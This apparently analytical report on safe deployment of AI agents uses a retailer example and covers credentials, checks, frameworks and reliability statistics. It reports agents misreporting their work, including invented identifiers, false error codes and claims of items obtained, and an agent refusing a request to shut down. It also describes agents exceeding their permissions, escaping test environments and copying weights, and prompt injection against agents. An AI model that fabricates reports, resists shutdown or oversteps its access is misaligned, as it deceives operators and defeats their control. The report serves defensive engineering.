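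False reports are also common outside coding. In an early run, an AURA agent invented 904 session identifiers and attached real collection names to them, which made them look plausible. A simple program now removes any identifier that wasn't in the input. When about 25 Fortune journalists gave another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, dozens of requests at once, it noted that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

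Checks during a task are more useful as the task gets longer. Gradient Flow's *Nine Practical Rules for Agents Doing Real Work*, a newsletter post by Ben Lorica, points out that an agent with a 95% success rate on each step has only about a 60% chance of completing ten steps without an error (0.95¹⁰), if the errors are independent. If a check after each step catches four errors in five and the agent corrects them, the success rate per step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to about 90%.

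The checks need maintenance too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers silent failures in a single production agent system, whose developer turned lessons from 22 incidents into 827 checks. A check can also pass bad work if its criterion is incomplete. If the retailer's program confirms only that some customer called Maria Lopez is gone, it will approve the deletion even if the wrong Maria Lopez was removed.

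Coding, shopping and media deployments strongly support this heuristic, as do benchmarks. The coding evidence is not fully independent, though, because Yang and colleagues used sessions from SWE-chat and started part of their analysis from cases that Tang and colleagues had already labelled.

### Make it easy for the agent to stop and ask

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, examines what agents do when no honest answer satisfies all their rules. For example, a customer-service agent might have to stay in character, keep certain data private and never send the customer elsewhere. If its database fails, the agent can't answer the customer's question or refer them to someone who could. The researchers found that agents in such situations invented explanations, such as false error codes, and then kept doing so.

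The remedy is to give the agent at least one honest response that its rules always allow. The retailer's agent could have a tool that passes the ticket to staff with a note on what is missing. The retailer should also count a handover as an acceptable result when it measures the agent's performance, or the agent's developers will have a reason to discourage handovers.

Clarifying questions could also prevent some ordinary errors. Tang and colleagues found that 27% of breakdowns involved an agent misreading what the developer wanted, and that in 44% of those the developer had left an important gap in the request. A question might therefore have helped in up to about 12% of all breakdowns, but only if the agent had noticed the gap.

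Asking too often is also a failure. In some of the violations in the same data, agents asked for confirmation after a developer had told them not to. If an agent works unattended overnight, a question may go unanswered until morning, so the retailer needs a default, such as leaving the account unchanged and moving on to the next ticket.

Operators need a stop control in the harness that works whether or not the agent agrees to stop. Vendo refused when a Fortune journalist asked it to shut down and hand control to a person. That may have been the right response to a customer, since anyone could sabotage an agent that shut down on request.

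Direct evidence for this heuristic is limited. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written by the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, describes consulting a human board about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties. This is a self-report, and it doesn't show how often the agent should have asked but didn't. A better test would give agents tasks with known gaps and count their useful and needless questions.

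### Treat everything the agent reads as untrusted

A model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text, so a web page, file or email can change what the agent does. The agent still has to use what it reads, so in practice the heuristic means that nothing it reads should expand its permissions. A retailer's agent can learn from a customer's email which parcel is late, but the email shouldn't give it permission to open another customer's account.

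Anthropic warns that a safe tool can deliver unsafe text. Its staff can inspect the program that connects Claude to a code-hosting site, but that doesn't make every document on the site trustworthy. Tools that run on another company's servers are also risky because that company can change them after the customer approves them. Anthropic recommends trying unreviewed tools on fake data first.

Text from colleagues and other agents needs the same caution. After the February exercise, staff at Anthropic discussed the harmful prompt in an internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anything harmful that an agent saves to its memory can affect later sessions. If one agent summarises a web page for another, the second may trust the summary more than it would have trusted the page.

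Ordinary persuasion can mislead an agent, just as hidden text can. In the newsroom trial, the shop agent accepted a company rule that a journalist had invented. In Project Vend, an employee convinced the agent, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name. Vendo did reject a forged letter on hotel stationery, but the agents and tricks differed, so its refusal doesn't show that the problem has been solved.

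Anthropic can have a small model inspect the results of tool calls before the main model reads them. This adds delay and misses some attacks, but inspecting the log afterwards may find nothing, because a successful attack can look like a series of authorised requests. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts in which they could adapt. An attacker who can send unlimited emails is closer to the second case.

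Researchers have demonstrated this weakness many times, but it accounts for few of the harmful real-world incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. A company should therefore limit what such an attack could reach and not rely on text filters alone.

### Prefer well-tested security components to custom ones

In the incidents that Anthropic describes, the standard isolation software held, including the programs that run virtual machines and those that restrict which operating system functions other programs can use. The part that failed was the traffic filter Anthropic built itself. Standard components have survived years of attacks, which exposed many of their faults before any agent relied on them.

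Two things limit what we can conclude from this. Anthropic put most of its review effort for claude.ai into the newer parts it had built, so it was more likely to find faults there. Custom parts also often do work that no standard part can. For example, Anthropic explains that only the virtual machine can identify which session a request came from, so it fixed the faulty filter with another custom filter.

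So the retailer should use its database's existing permission system to restrict the agent, and write custom code only for what that system can't handle, such as matching a command to the customer who logged in. The custom code should be small, and someone other than its author should test it. A standard component has drawbacks too, including updates the retailer doesn't control and settings that staff can get wrong.

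This heuristic rests on one company's report about its own products. It fits long experience in computer security, but that experience predates agents and isn't separate evidence about them.

### Whether practitioners' agreement is independent

Lorica reports in Gradient Flow that teams with very different products are independently making almost the same choices. Kaffes, a computer scientist at Columbia University, offers a shorter list in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*: tracking every change, simulating actions first, and putting safeguards at several levels. The table compares both with practices at Anthropic and Disney.

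| Heuristic | Anthropic's containment account | Gradient Flow | Kim and colleagues | Kaffes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits outside the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Yes | Narrow only | Narrow only | No |
| Test apart from live, protected backups | Partly | No | Test and live only | Test and live only |
| Approval for actions the reviewer can judge | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
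| Checks against actual state | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Easy to stop and ask | No | Partly | No | No |
| Untrusted inputs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Well-tested components | Yes | No | No | No |

The lists agree most about hard limits and least about untrusted inputs and well-tested components. But leaving a heuristic off a list doesn't mean rejecting it. AURA, for example, reads a company's own viewing records, so Kim and colleagues had less reason to worry about hostile text.

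Other lists overlap with these. The tutorial *Agents in the Wild*, by Yang and colleagues at Georgetown, Bloomberg, Salesforce and Microsoft, recommends verification, fallbacks and human supervision. Silent failures were a main concern for the panel in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026).

Some sources appear to agree only because one repeats another. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* retells Anthropic's account, and PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) retells the newsroom trial.

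Practitioners who have never met can also share sources. They read the same engineering blogs, build on the same few models and learned the same security rules before agents existed. If ten teams use one model and it misreports its work in all ten products, they have all found the same weakness. Their agreement is still useful to other customers of that model, but it is weaker evidence about agents built on a different one.

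It is useful to ask which failure led to each heuristic. Kim and colleagues added their identifier check after finding 904 invented identifiers, and Anthropic describes its own failed filter. Lorica mostly cites unnamed teams, whose experience readers can't check, and his post also promotes a conference he helps to organise. Kaffes gives no specific case. By this test, the agreement between Anthropic and Disney on hard limits and restricted access is the most convincing, because each company learned from a different kind of work.

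Lorica and Anthropic also agree that agents should follow a fixed procedure, a rule outside the eight. Anthropic found that making the shop agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of its most effective changes. Lorica advises building an agent around a process that people in its field already trust, such as a support team's rules for when to escalate. Their agreement is encouraging but may not be independent, because Lorica could have read about Project Vend.

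### When heuristics conflict

Isolating an agent can hide its activity from a company's security team. When Anthropic offered Cowork to large businesses, their security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't show what was happening inside it. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept that software out, so it detected only a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

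Removing the isolation would be a poor solution, because monitoring can detect damage without preventing it. A company could instead have the harness, which runs outside the virtual machine, send each tool call to the monitoring system as it happens. Security staff would then see what the agent requested, but not everything its code did inside the virtual machine. That may not be enough if the company is legally required to monitor every program on its computers, so it should check before buying the product.

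The more actions a reviewer has to approve, the less attention they can give each one. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, ten of them harmful. If a reviewer has to approve all 1,000 and gets so tired that they refuse only one harmful action in ten, they stop one. If the company instead sends them only the 50 most consequential actions, including six of the harmful ones, and they refuse two-thirds of those six, they stop four, even though they never see the remaining four harmful actions.

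These numbers are invented, but they show what a company has to estimate. The shorter list is better as long as the reviewer refuses more than one in six of the harmful actions on it. The shorter list also depends on choosing the right 50 actions, so the company should regularly review a random sample of the other 950. If harmful actions keep turning up in the sample, a hard limit may deal with them better than another approval prompt. The agent's questions also take up the reviewer's attention, so the company should count them with the approvals.

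Checking that an agent finished its task can conflict with keeping credentials narrow, because a checker needs to see the live system to know what the agent did. Giving the agent more access would be the wrong fix, since only the checker needs it. The retailer can give a separate checker permission to read the account numbers and status of both Maria Lopezes, but not to change either account or see what the women bought.

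## How to map heuristics onto principles, frameworks and design patterns

The retailer's support team calls its new rule "the Lopez rule", a name the team understands but an auditor, a new developer or another company wouldn't. Mapping a heuristic means recording which principle it serves, which entries in published frameworks cover the same problem, and which design pattern puts it into practice.

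Comparing rules with a framework can reveal gaps. The retailer might find that it has five rules about what its agent can access and none about restarting the agent after an incident. It might also find an option it hadn't considered, such as handling a task without an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in four other countries suggest in their joint guidance that organisations consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since the alternatives may carry less risk. For example, the retailer may only need to give logged-in customers a button for deleting their accounts.

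A mapping also gives people in different companies the same words for the same problem. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov. If the retailer and its model supplier file a failure under the same entry number, each can find the other's cases without guessing how the other described them.

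A heuristic rarely specifies who has to carry it out, so the mapping should. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, describes a case in which responsibility was split. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service that their keys to outside AI providers had leaked. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. OpenCode could not cancel the keys. Each account holder had to do that with the provider that issued the key, and might not have known about the leak.

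Auditors need to know why a control exists, and so does anyone who later wants to remove it because it slows them down. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, predicts that the voluntary practices NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used AI reasonably. It also suggests having a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. A company should therefore get legal advice before copying incident details into a mapping that outsiders will read.

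### One heuristic, mapped in full

"Issue narrow, short-lived credentials" is a good heuristic to map because the PocketOS deletion shows what can happen without it.

| Level | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lesson | A token made for managing web domains could also delete live data, and it still worked when an agent found it. |
| Heuristic | Issue narrow, short-lived credentials. |
| Principle | Least privilege |
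| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | PR.AA-05, on access permissions |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Design pattern | A gateway that issues a token for one job and checks every call |
| Test | Try forbidden calls with valid, expired and cancelled tokens, and confirm each refusal in the host's log. |

Least privilege covers both halves of the heuristic, but it doesn't specify how narrow access has to be, just as it didn't settle the retailer's choice between tables and records.

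NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. In the code PR.AA-05, "PR" stands for Protect and "AA" for the category on identity, authentication and access control. The entry covers setting, enforcing and reviewing access permissions in line with least privilege and the separation of duties. It fits the "narrow" half of the heuristic well, but it doesn't set a lifetime for credentials, so a company could review a year-long token every quarter and reasonably claim to meet it.

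The joint guidance from the five countries, which CISA announced on 1 May 2026, fills that gap. According to the security blogger jcmunera, it recommends using short-lived credentials instead of long-lived secrets and withdrawing an agent's privileges as soon as each sub-task ends. The retailer should record both sources, because neither covers the whole heuristic.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its list for agents in December 2025. The matching entry is ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse, according to Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026). PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes several forms of this abuse. In one, a powerful agent passes its full access to another agent that needs only a little of it. In another, an agent stores a credential in its memory and a later session misuses it.

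ASI03 is a good but imperfect match, because the OWASP GenAI Security Project presents it as a way attackers can subvert an agent, and the PocketOS failure involved no attacker. The mapping should note that the failure was an accident, or a later reader may conclude that a filter for malicious text would have prevented it. PointGuard AI describes ASI03 as the agent version of an older OWASP entry, Excessive Agency, which the retailer could record as a second match.

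Anyone building such a table should copy the numbers, titles and version from the publisher's own document, because secondary sources vary. OWASP's press release mentions "Agent Behavior Hijacking", while Auth0 lists what is apparently the same entry as "Agent Goal Hijack". Numbers also change between versions. The Cybersecurity Framework's PR.AA-05 was PR.AC-4 in the previous version. NIST is also drafting a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the framework to AI, and has asked for comments on its structure and topics, so any mapping to the draft will need rechecking when NIST finishes it.

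### The design pattern and its test

In this pattern, the agent never holds the host's credential. When it needs to change a web domain, it asks a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the host. The gateway checks which agent is asking and for which job, then issues a token that names one operation, one resource and an expiry time. It forwards each of the agent's calls to the host only if the call matches the token, and cancels the token when the job ends. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) includes this arrangement in a list of controls for companies, and recommends giving every agent its own identity so that no two share a credential.

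The pattern works only if the gateway is the agent's sole route to the host. An agent that can read a file containing a powerful token could bypass the gateway. Because Railway doesn't list tokens limited to one kind of operation, the gateway would have to hold a broader Railway token and enforce the limit itself. That protects the company from its agent but makes the gateway a more valuable target for attackers. If the gateway goes down, every agent that depends on it stops working.

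PocketOS could test this setup on a spare volume with invented data:

- Make a permitted change to a test domain, which should succeed.
- Use the same valid token to delete the spare volume, then to change another project's domain. Both calls should fail.
- Repeat the permitted change after the token expires, and again with a new token after staff cancel it early. Both calls should fail.
- Search every file and setting the agent can read for other working credentials. This check could have found the token that the PocketOS agent used.

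The team should also time how long it takes to list and cancel every credential an agent could use. The BeyondTrust article that Lebanon24 summarises recommends timing the listing step as a measure of readiness. Cancelling matters because agents often connect to several services. Participants in the NIST workshop noted that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, and they named credential revocation as an area that needs more attention.

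### The ten practices of October 2026

The table lists the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA by stage. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, so the last column suggests what a retailer could take from each stage.

| Stage | Practices | Main recommendations | A retailer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Least privilege, single-use infrastructure, network access only to approved addresses, drills, and a risk assessment before each run or group of runs | A senior manager accepts the agent's permissions before launch. |
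| Detect | 3–4 | Define each agent's boundary, monitor the model, harness, host and network, and test the monitors by attacking them | Staff add an invented customer that no ticket should lead to, and get an alert if the agent opens the record. |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve evidence, shut down affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials | Staff also pause the refund agent if it uses the same harness. |
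| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified versions, confirm that the safeguards work and replay the incident | Staff replay the Lopez ticket before they restore permission to delete. |
| Report | 8–10 | Notify affected parties and the government, and share information with the public where appropriate | The retailer tells the other Maria Lopez. |

Some of the advice assumes a much more capable agent than the retailer's. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to treat an agent's outputs as possible attacks on the systems that monitor it. They single out two ways an agent could escape control: copying its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and running a model where nobody is monitoring it. For incidents during training, they warn against recovery methods that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to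 detect later.

ExecutiveGov reports that the ten practices build on NIST's existing guidance for handling cybersecurity incidents and on its AI centre's work running secure tests of advanced models. They also follow the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, and members of a NIST group on agent monitoring and containment gave feedback. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, notes that the guidance came after a summer in which several AI companies said their models had escaped test environments. This is a solid basis for advice, but the practices are too new for anyone to know whether organisations that follow them have fewer or milder incidents.

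TechRadar calls the document the first joint government attempt to apply incident response to this kind of failure. That seems safer than National Law Review's broader description of it as the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents, which overlooks the five-country guidance from May.

### Whom the practices protect

TechRadar's article argues that the practices serve the companies developing agents better than the organisations those agents harm. By the article's count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half affected an outside party, and none of the outside parties the article names was training or testing an agent at the time.

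Two of his examples come from the text of the practices. Practice 3.2 covers monitoring the model, harness, host and network, but not the accounts, permissions and tokens through which an agent acts on someone else's system. Practice 6.4 calls for an AI company to revoke credentials it controls. If an agent created new access for itself inside the retailer's systems, the retailer would have to find and remove that access.

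The objection is fair, though Practice 8 does cover notifying third parties. Notification helps only if the AI company knows whom to contact and contacts them promptly. The agencies also say the practices may apply to deployers. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans broader guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

The BeyondTrust article also points out that an investigator usually can't tell early on whether an action was "uninstructed", as the agencies' definition requires. At that point the investigator has an account name, its permissions and a list of actions. Both critics work for companies that sell security products, and BeyondTrust specialises in the identity controls its article emphasises. Their reading of the gap still seems right, and the retailer can act on it without buying anything. It can publish a security contact, keep its own logs of what outside accounts do, and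 search for new accounts and permissions after any intrusion.

### CASE: four layers and 62 incidents

Telukunta and colleagues argue that companies need a different kind of control for each scale at which agents operate. CASE has four layers, each based on an older field:

- control theory for a single agent, which covers its limits, monitoring and correction
- complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, where one agent's mistake can spread
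- supervisory cybernetics for people overseeing agents, including whether they can keep up
- engineering operations for large numbers of agents, including deployment, cost and rollback.

To test the scheme, they screened 363 reports and kept 62 incidents. A model read each report twice, with differently worded instructions, and extracted the details. Fixed rules then assigned a main layer, defined as the earliest layer that could have stopped the failure, and listed any others involved as secondary. The first author settled disagreements. Agreement between the two readings (kappa) was 0.83, but this isn't an independent check because both came from the same model. When a second company's model did the same task, kappa fell to 0.643. Resolving those disagreements increased the collection from 50 incidents to 62.

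The researchers had predicted that a material share of the incidents would belong mainly to the second or third layer. Only nine (15%) did, while 52 (84%) belonged to the first, and the researchers report the prediction as "not supported as stated". They attribute this to their rule of choosing the earliest layer, which puts most cases in the first because a well-controlled single agent could have prevented most failures.

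They put more weight on a different result, that 51 of the 62 incidents (82%) involved more than one layer. This figure depends on the secondary labels, on which the two companies' models rarely agreed. The average overlap, the number of layers both models listed divided by the number either listed, was 0.173. If one model listed layers 2 and 4 and the other listed 3 and 4, the overlap would be 0.33, about twice the average. The models may still have agreed that some second layer was involved, so the 82% could be roughly right. But a company shouldn't use these labels to decide which second layer to fix.

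CASE also scores a company's maturity from 0 to 1, and the weakest layer gets most of the weight:

score = 0.6 × lowest layer score + 0.4 × average layer score

All 35 public deployments the researchers scored fell in the lowest band, below 0.25. The most common pattern was 0.25 on three layers and zero on the layer for groups of agents, which gives 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075. The researchers counted any control without public evidence as absent, so some companies' scores are probably too low. The formula also doesn't adjust for layers that don't apply. If the retailer ran one agent and had perfect scores on the other three layers, it would still score only 0.30 because of the zero for groups of agents.

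The incidents therefore tested how CASE classifies failures, with mixed results, but not whether its controls prevent them. The researchers also describe a deployment system based on their experience at large companies, and report that override and rollback procedures lost their value unless staff practised them. This is useful advice, but the example illustrates the framework without testing it.

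### A catalogue of resilience patterns

Paul and Nandy (2026) tested their remedies in *Compound AI System Reliability*. They collected 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies. Two researchers coded each incident separately and grouped the results into 23 failure modes. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.84 only after two rounds of reconciling differences, so the figure doesn't show how well two new coders would agree.

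They then built a test system with six components and created one fault for each failure mode. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each candidate pattern.

| Pattern | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calling a component that keeps failing and returns a fallback response | Failures spread to 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
| Output quality gate | Checks quality between components | Caught 73% of silent declines in quality |
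| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and usage limits | 28% of simultaneous requests affected, down from 78% |
| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense as well as its format | Caught 81% of errors that passed format checks |
| Typed interface | Enforces an exact data format between components | 92% fewer failures where components connect |

With three or more patterns in place, average recovery time fell from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. That comparison favors the patterns, because the baseline had only unstructured monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that they didn't compare their patterns with retrying failed calls after increasing delays, which many companies already do. They ran everything on one test system, not in live use. The patterns also have drawbacks, as quality gates slowed requests by a median of 120 milliseconds and isolation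 raised peak memory use by 18%.

This is better evidence than CASE offers for its controls, but it doesn't support the credential heuristic. Six of the incidents, about 4%, involved an agent gaining extra permissions through a tool, yet none of the five patterns restricts credentials. The retailer could also misread Paul and Nandy's finding that isolation cut the "blast radius" by 64%. They use the term for the share of requests a fault affects, not the damage an agent could do with its access, so the figure doesn't support the retailer's rule about customer records.

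### NVIDIA's framework: starting from attacks

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) start with possible risks and then look for them by attacking an agent in a sandbox. One AI agent attacks the system from inside its normal workflow, for example by planting instructions in a document the system will retrieve. An evaluator agent examines each step to see what went wrong. A defender agent then restricts tools and checks inputs at the weak points the attacks exposed. A fourth agent would oversee the whole system, but the researchers leave it for future work.

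The researchers tried this approach on NVIDIA's own research assistant and published 10,796 records of its runs. The security tests include 2,596 runs without defences and 2,600 with them. The approach can find weaknesses before they harm anyone, but the results depend on which attacks the researchers consider, and they apply most directly to the product tested.

The framework ranks compromised permissions as a high-impact risk, which supports giving the credential heuristic priority. But it ranks passing a wrong value to a tool as low impact. That might mean only a failed search for a research assistant, but at the retailer, a wrong customer number could erase someone's account. Ghosh and colleagues also advise judging risk by what an agent can access and do, so the retailer should adjust the ranking.

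*Agentic Design Patterns*, by Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026), derives 12 patterns from system theory. It only illustrates them, by applying them on paper to ReAct, a common agent design that alternates reasoning with action. This shows how someone could use the patterns but not whether they would improve an agent.

| Framework | Starting point | What the researchers tested | What remains untested |
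|---|---|---|---|
| Telukunta and colleagues | Four older fields | Whether 62 incidents fit the four layers | Whether the controls reduce failures |
| Paul and Nandy | 150 incidents | Five patterns against created faults | The same patterns in live use or against ordinary retries |
| Ghosh and colleagues | A list of possible risks | Attacks on one product, with and without defences | The overseeing agent |
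| Dao and colleagues | System theory | Nothing beyond a worked example | Whether the patterns improve an agent |

### How mapping goes wrong

People sometimes force a case into a category because a form requires an answer. Telukunta and colleagues treat ordinary software security as a precondition that lies outside their four layers. Yet they assigned one incident, which they describe as a classical software break-in, to the human oversight layer. A fit is forced when the category's usual remedy wouldn't have prevented the failure. More training for human supervisors, for example, doesn't repair a flaw that lets an intruder run code on a server. An "outside this framework" option is easy to add and keeps the other categories meaningful.

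The opposite mistake is to drop a lesson because no entry matches it. In the retailer's near miss, the agent told a customer that it had deleted her account when it hadn't. The Cybersecurity Framework has no obvious place for a false closing message, so an employee might leave that lesson out. Comparing the number of lessons in the incident files and the mapping can reveal such omissions. If the files contain nine and the mapping contains seven, someone should be able to account for the other two. Lessons without an entry belong on a separate list, which the retailer can also send to the framework's publisher.

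A completed mapping can make an untested control look effective. The CASE score partly allows this, because a company can reach 0.50 on a layer by documenting its controls and measuring how widely it uses them. Regular drills are required only at 0.75. An auditor can spot the problem by checking whether the evidence for each control includes a dated test or a record of the control refusing something. Policies and screenshots of settings don't show that a control works. Anthropic's traffic filter for Cowork would have looked fine in such a mapping until outsiders showed that an agent could send files through it to an attacker's account.

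A mapping can omit the conditions that made a lesson true, and this omission is the hardest to notice. The retailer's rule works because the login system, not the agent, identifies the customer, and the rule doesn't cover requests that arrive by email. A mapping that records only "least privilege, PR.AA-05" omits both facts. The retailer can check for this by giving the mapping to a developer who has never heard of Maria Lopez and asking for a design. If the developer proposes a ten-minute credential for whichever record the agent selects, the mapping hasn't made clear that the login system must identify the customer.

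## What deployment experience cannot show

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 deletion requests under the new rule and removes the right account every time. If staff can restore a deleted account in a minute, the retailer can reasonably be satisfied with that record, because an occasional mistake would do little harm. But if deletion is permanent, the retailer needs to know that mistakes are extremely rare, and 10,000 requests without a mistake aren't enough to establish that.

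### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a run fails, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate so high that a record this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still possible is the one that satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is

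*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. An agent that failed at that rate would cause about 300 failures in the next million runs. The record is also compatible with an agent that never fails, so 300 is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

Doctors use this rule for complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations. The approximation works when *n* is above 30. For smaller numbers, the retailer needs the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because only about five requests a month involve a shared name. If the agent handles all five correctly, its failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 45%. After about 60 requests, or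 a year, without a failure, the bound falls to about 5%.

The rule does not account for what people knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include that knowledge, and that a deliberately cautious 95% bound may backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. For example, if the retailer planned for 300 wrong deletions, it might switch off an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. But the retailer also already knows that agents at other companies have acted on the wrong target, so it has no reason to assume a rate near zero.

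### When 10,000 runs count as 100

Agent runs are often not independent, because they share a model, a harness and an environment. Suppose a software company runs its agent 100 times in each of 100 customers' systems and sees no failures, but the agent would fail only where a customer's test and live systems share an identifier. Repeating the task in one customer's system adds almost nothing after the first run, so the company has effectively run 100 tests, not 10,000. It can therefore be 95% confident only that the fault affects no more than about 3% of systems. If it sells the agent to 5,000 more customers, as many as 150 of them could have the fault.

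Shared causes also make failures happen together. If 300 wrong deletions are spread over a year, staff can stop the agent after the first few, but a faulty update could cause all 300 in an afternoon. A malicious instruction on a popular web page could reach every agent that reads the page.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. They asked what someone with no prior knowledge could conclude from a period *t₀* without failures. Under their model, the chance of getting through a further period *t* without one is

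*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. An observer would need to see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, before there was an even chance of a billion more. By the same formula, the retailer's agent has an even chance of another 10,000 clean runs and about a 1% chance of another million.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered several ways around the problem. One is to find and fix faults until the software is reliable enough. In test data they present from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces risk less. In one set of large systems, about a third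 of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Another option is to trust a developer's record. If a company has released eight agents that all proved safe, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance that the ninth is safe at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. That chance may be good enough for an agent that drafts emails, but not for one that controls a power station. The estimate also assumes that the ninth agent resembles the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure such similarity for software.

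A company can also add a second system to catch the first one's mistakes. If an agent errs once in 1,000 runs and a checker independently misses one error in 100, the rate of uncaught errors is one in 100,000 runs. But some inputs are hard for both. If the checker misses half of the agent's errors, the rate is one in 2,000, fifty times higher. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, combining the versions helped, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent. Two copies of the same model probably share even more weaknesses.

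Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was valid. They said they had not set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect. For example, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The retailer could easily run a million simulated deletions, but how far the result could be trusted would depend on whether the invented customers resemble real ones and whether the scoring program detects wrong deletions.

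### What self-driving cars later showed

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

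That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to test for them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't prove the cars' safety before their release, and called for other kinds of evidence and for rules that could change with the technology.

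A decade later, both halves of that conclusion look right. The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. They had 94% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo estimates the difference at 47 crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figure combines serious injuries with deaths, so it doesn't show how the death rates compare.

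The 5.4 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta are too few to show whether it has fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, and Waymo had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of also having none. Waymo's Atlanta figures on airbag deployments and injuries of any kind are more informative because those events are more common.

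These comparisons are possible because some of the exposure data is public. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles, took the crashes from reports filed under a federal order and the mileage from a public website. It built the human benchmark from state mileage data and police reports, matched to the same kinds of vehicle, road and place. But the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and critics want more independent evaluations, according to Quartz (2026).

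Agents have no equivalent of this system. If companies published runs, actions and failures by type of task, outsiders could estimate the rates of fairly common failures and compare products. They would also need a human benchmark, such as how often support staff delete the wrong account. They could learn little from the data about harms so rare that nobody has seen one.

Waymo's record also supports an objection to requiring proof of safety before deployment, because the cars had to drive to build that record before anyone could have proved them safe. This objection is good when each failure does limited harm and the operator can expand gradually, but much weaker when a single failure could affect thousands of people.

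### Why evidence ages

All of these calculations assume that the future resembles the past, which can quickly stop being true. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three unrelated changes in the product, made while the model's weights stayed the same.

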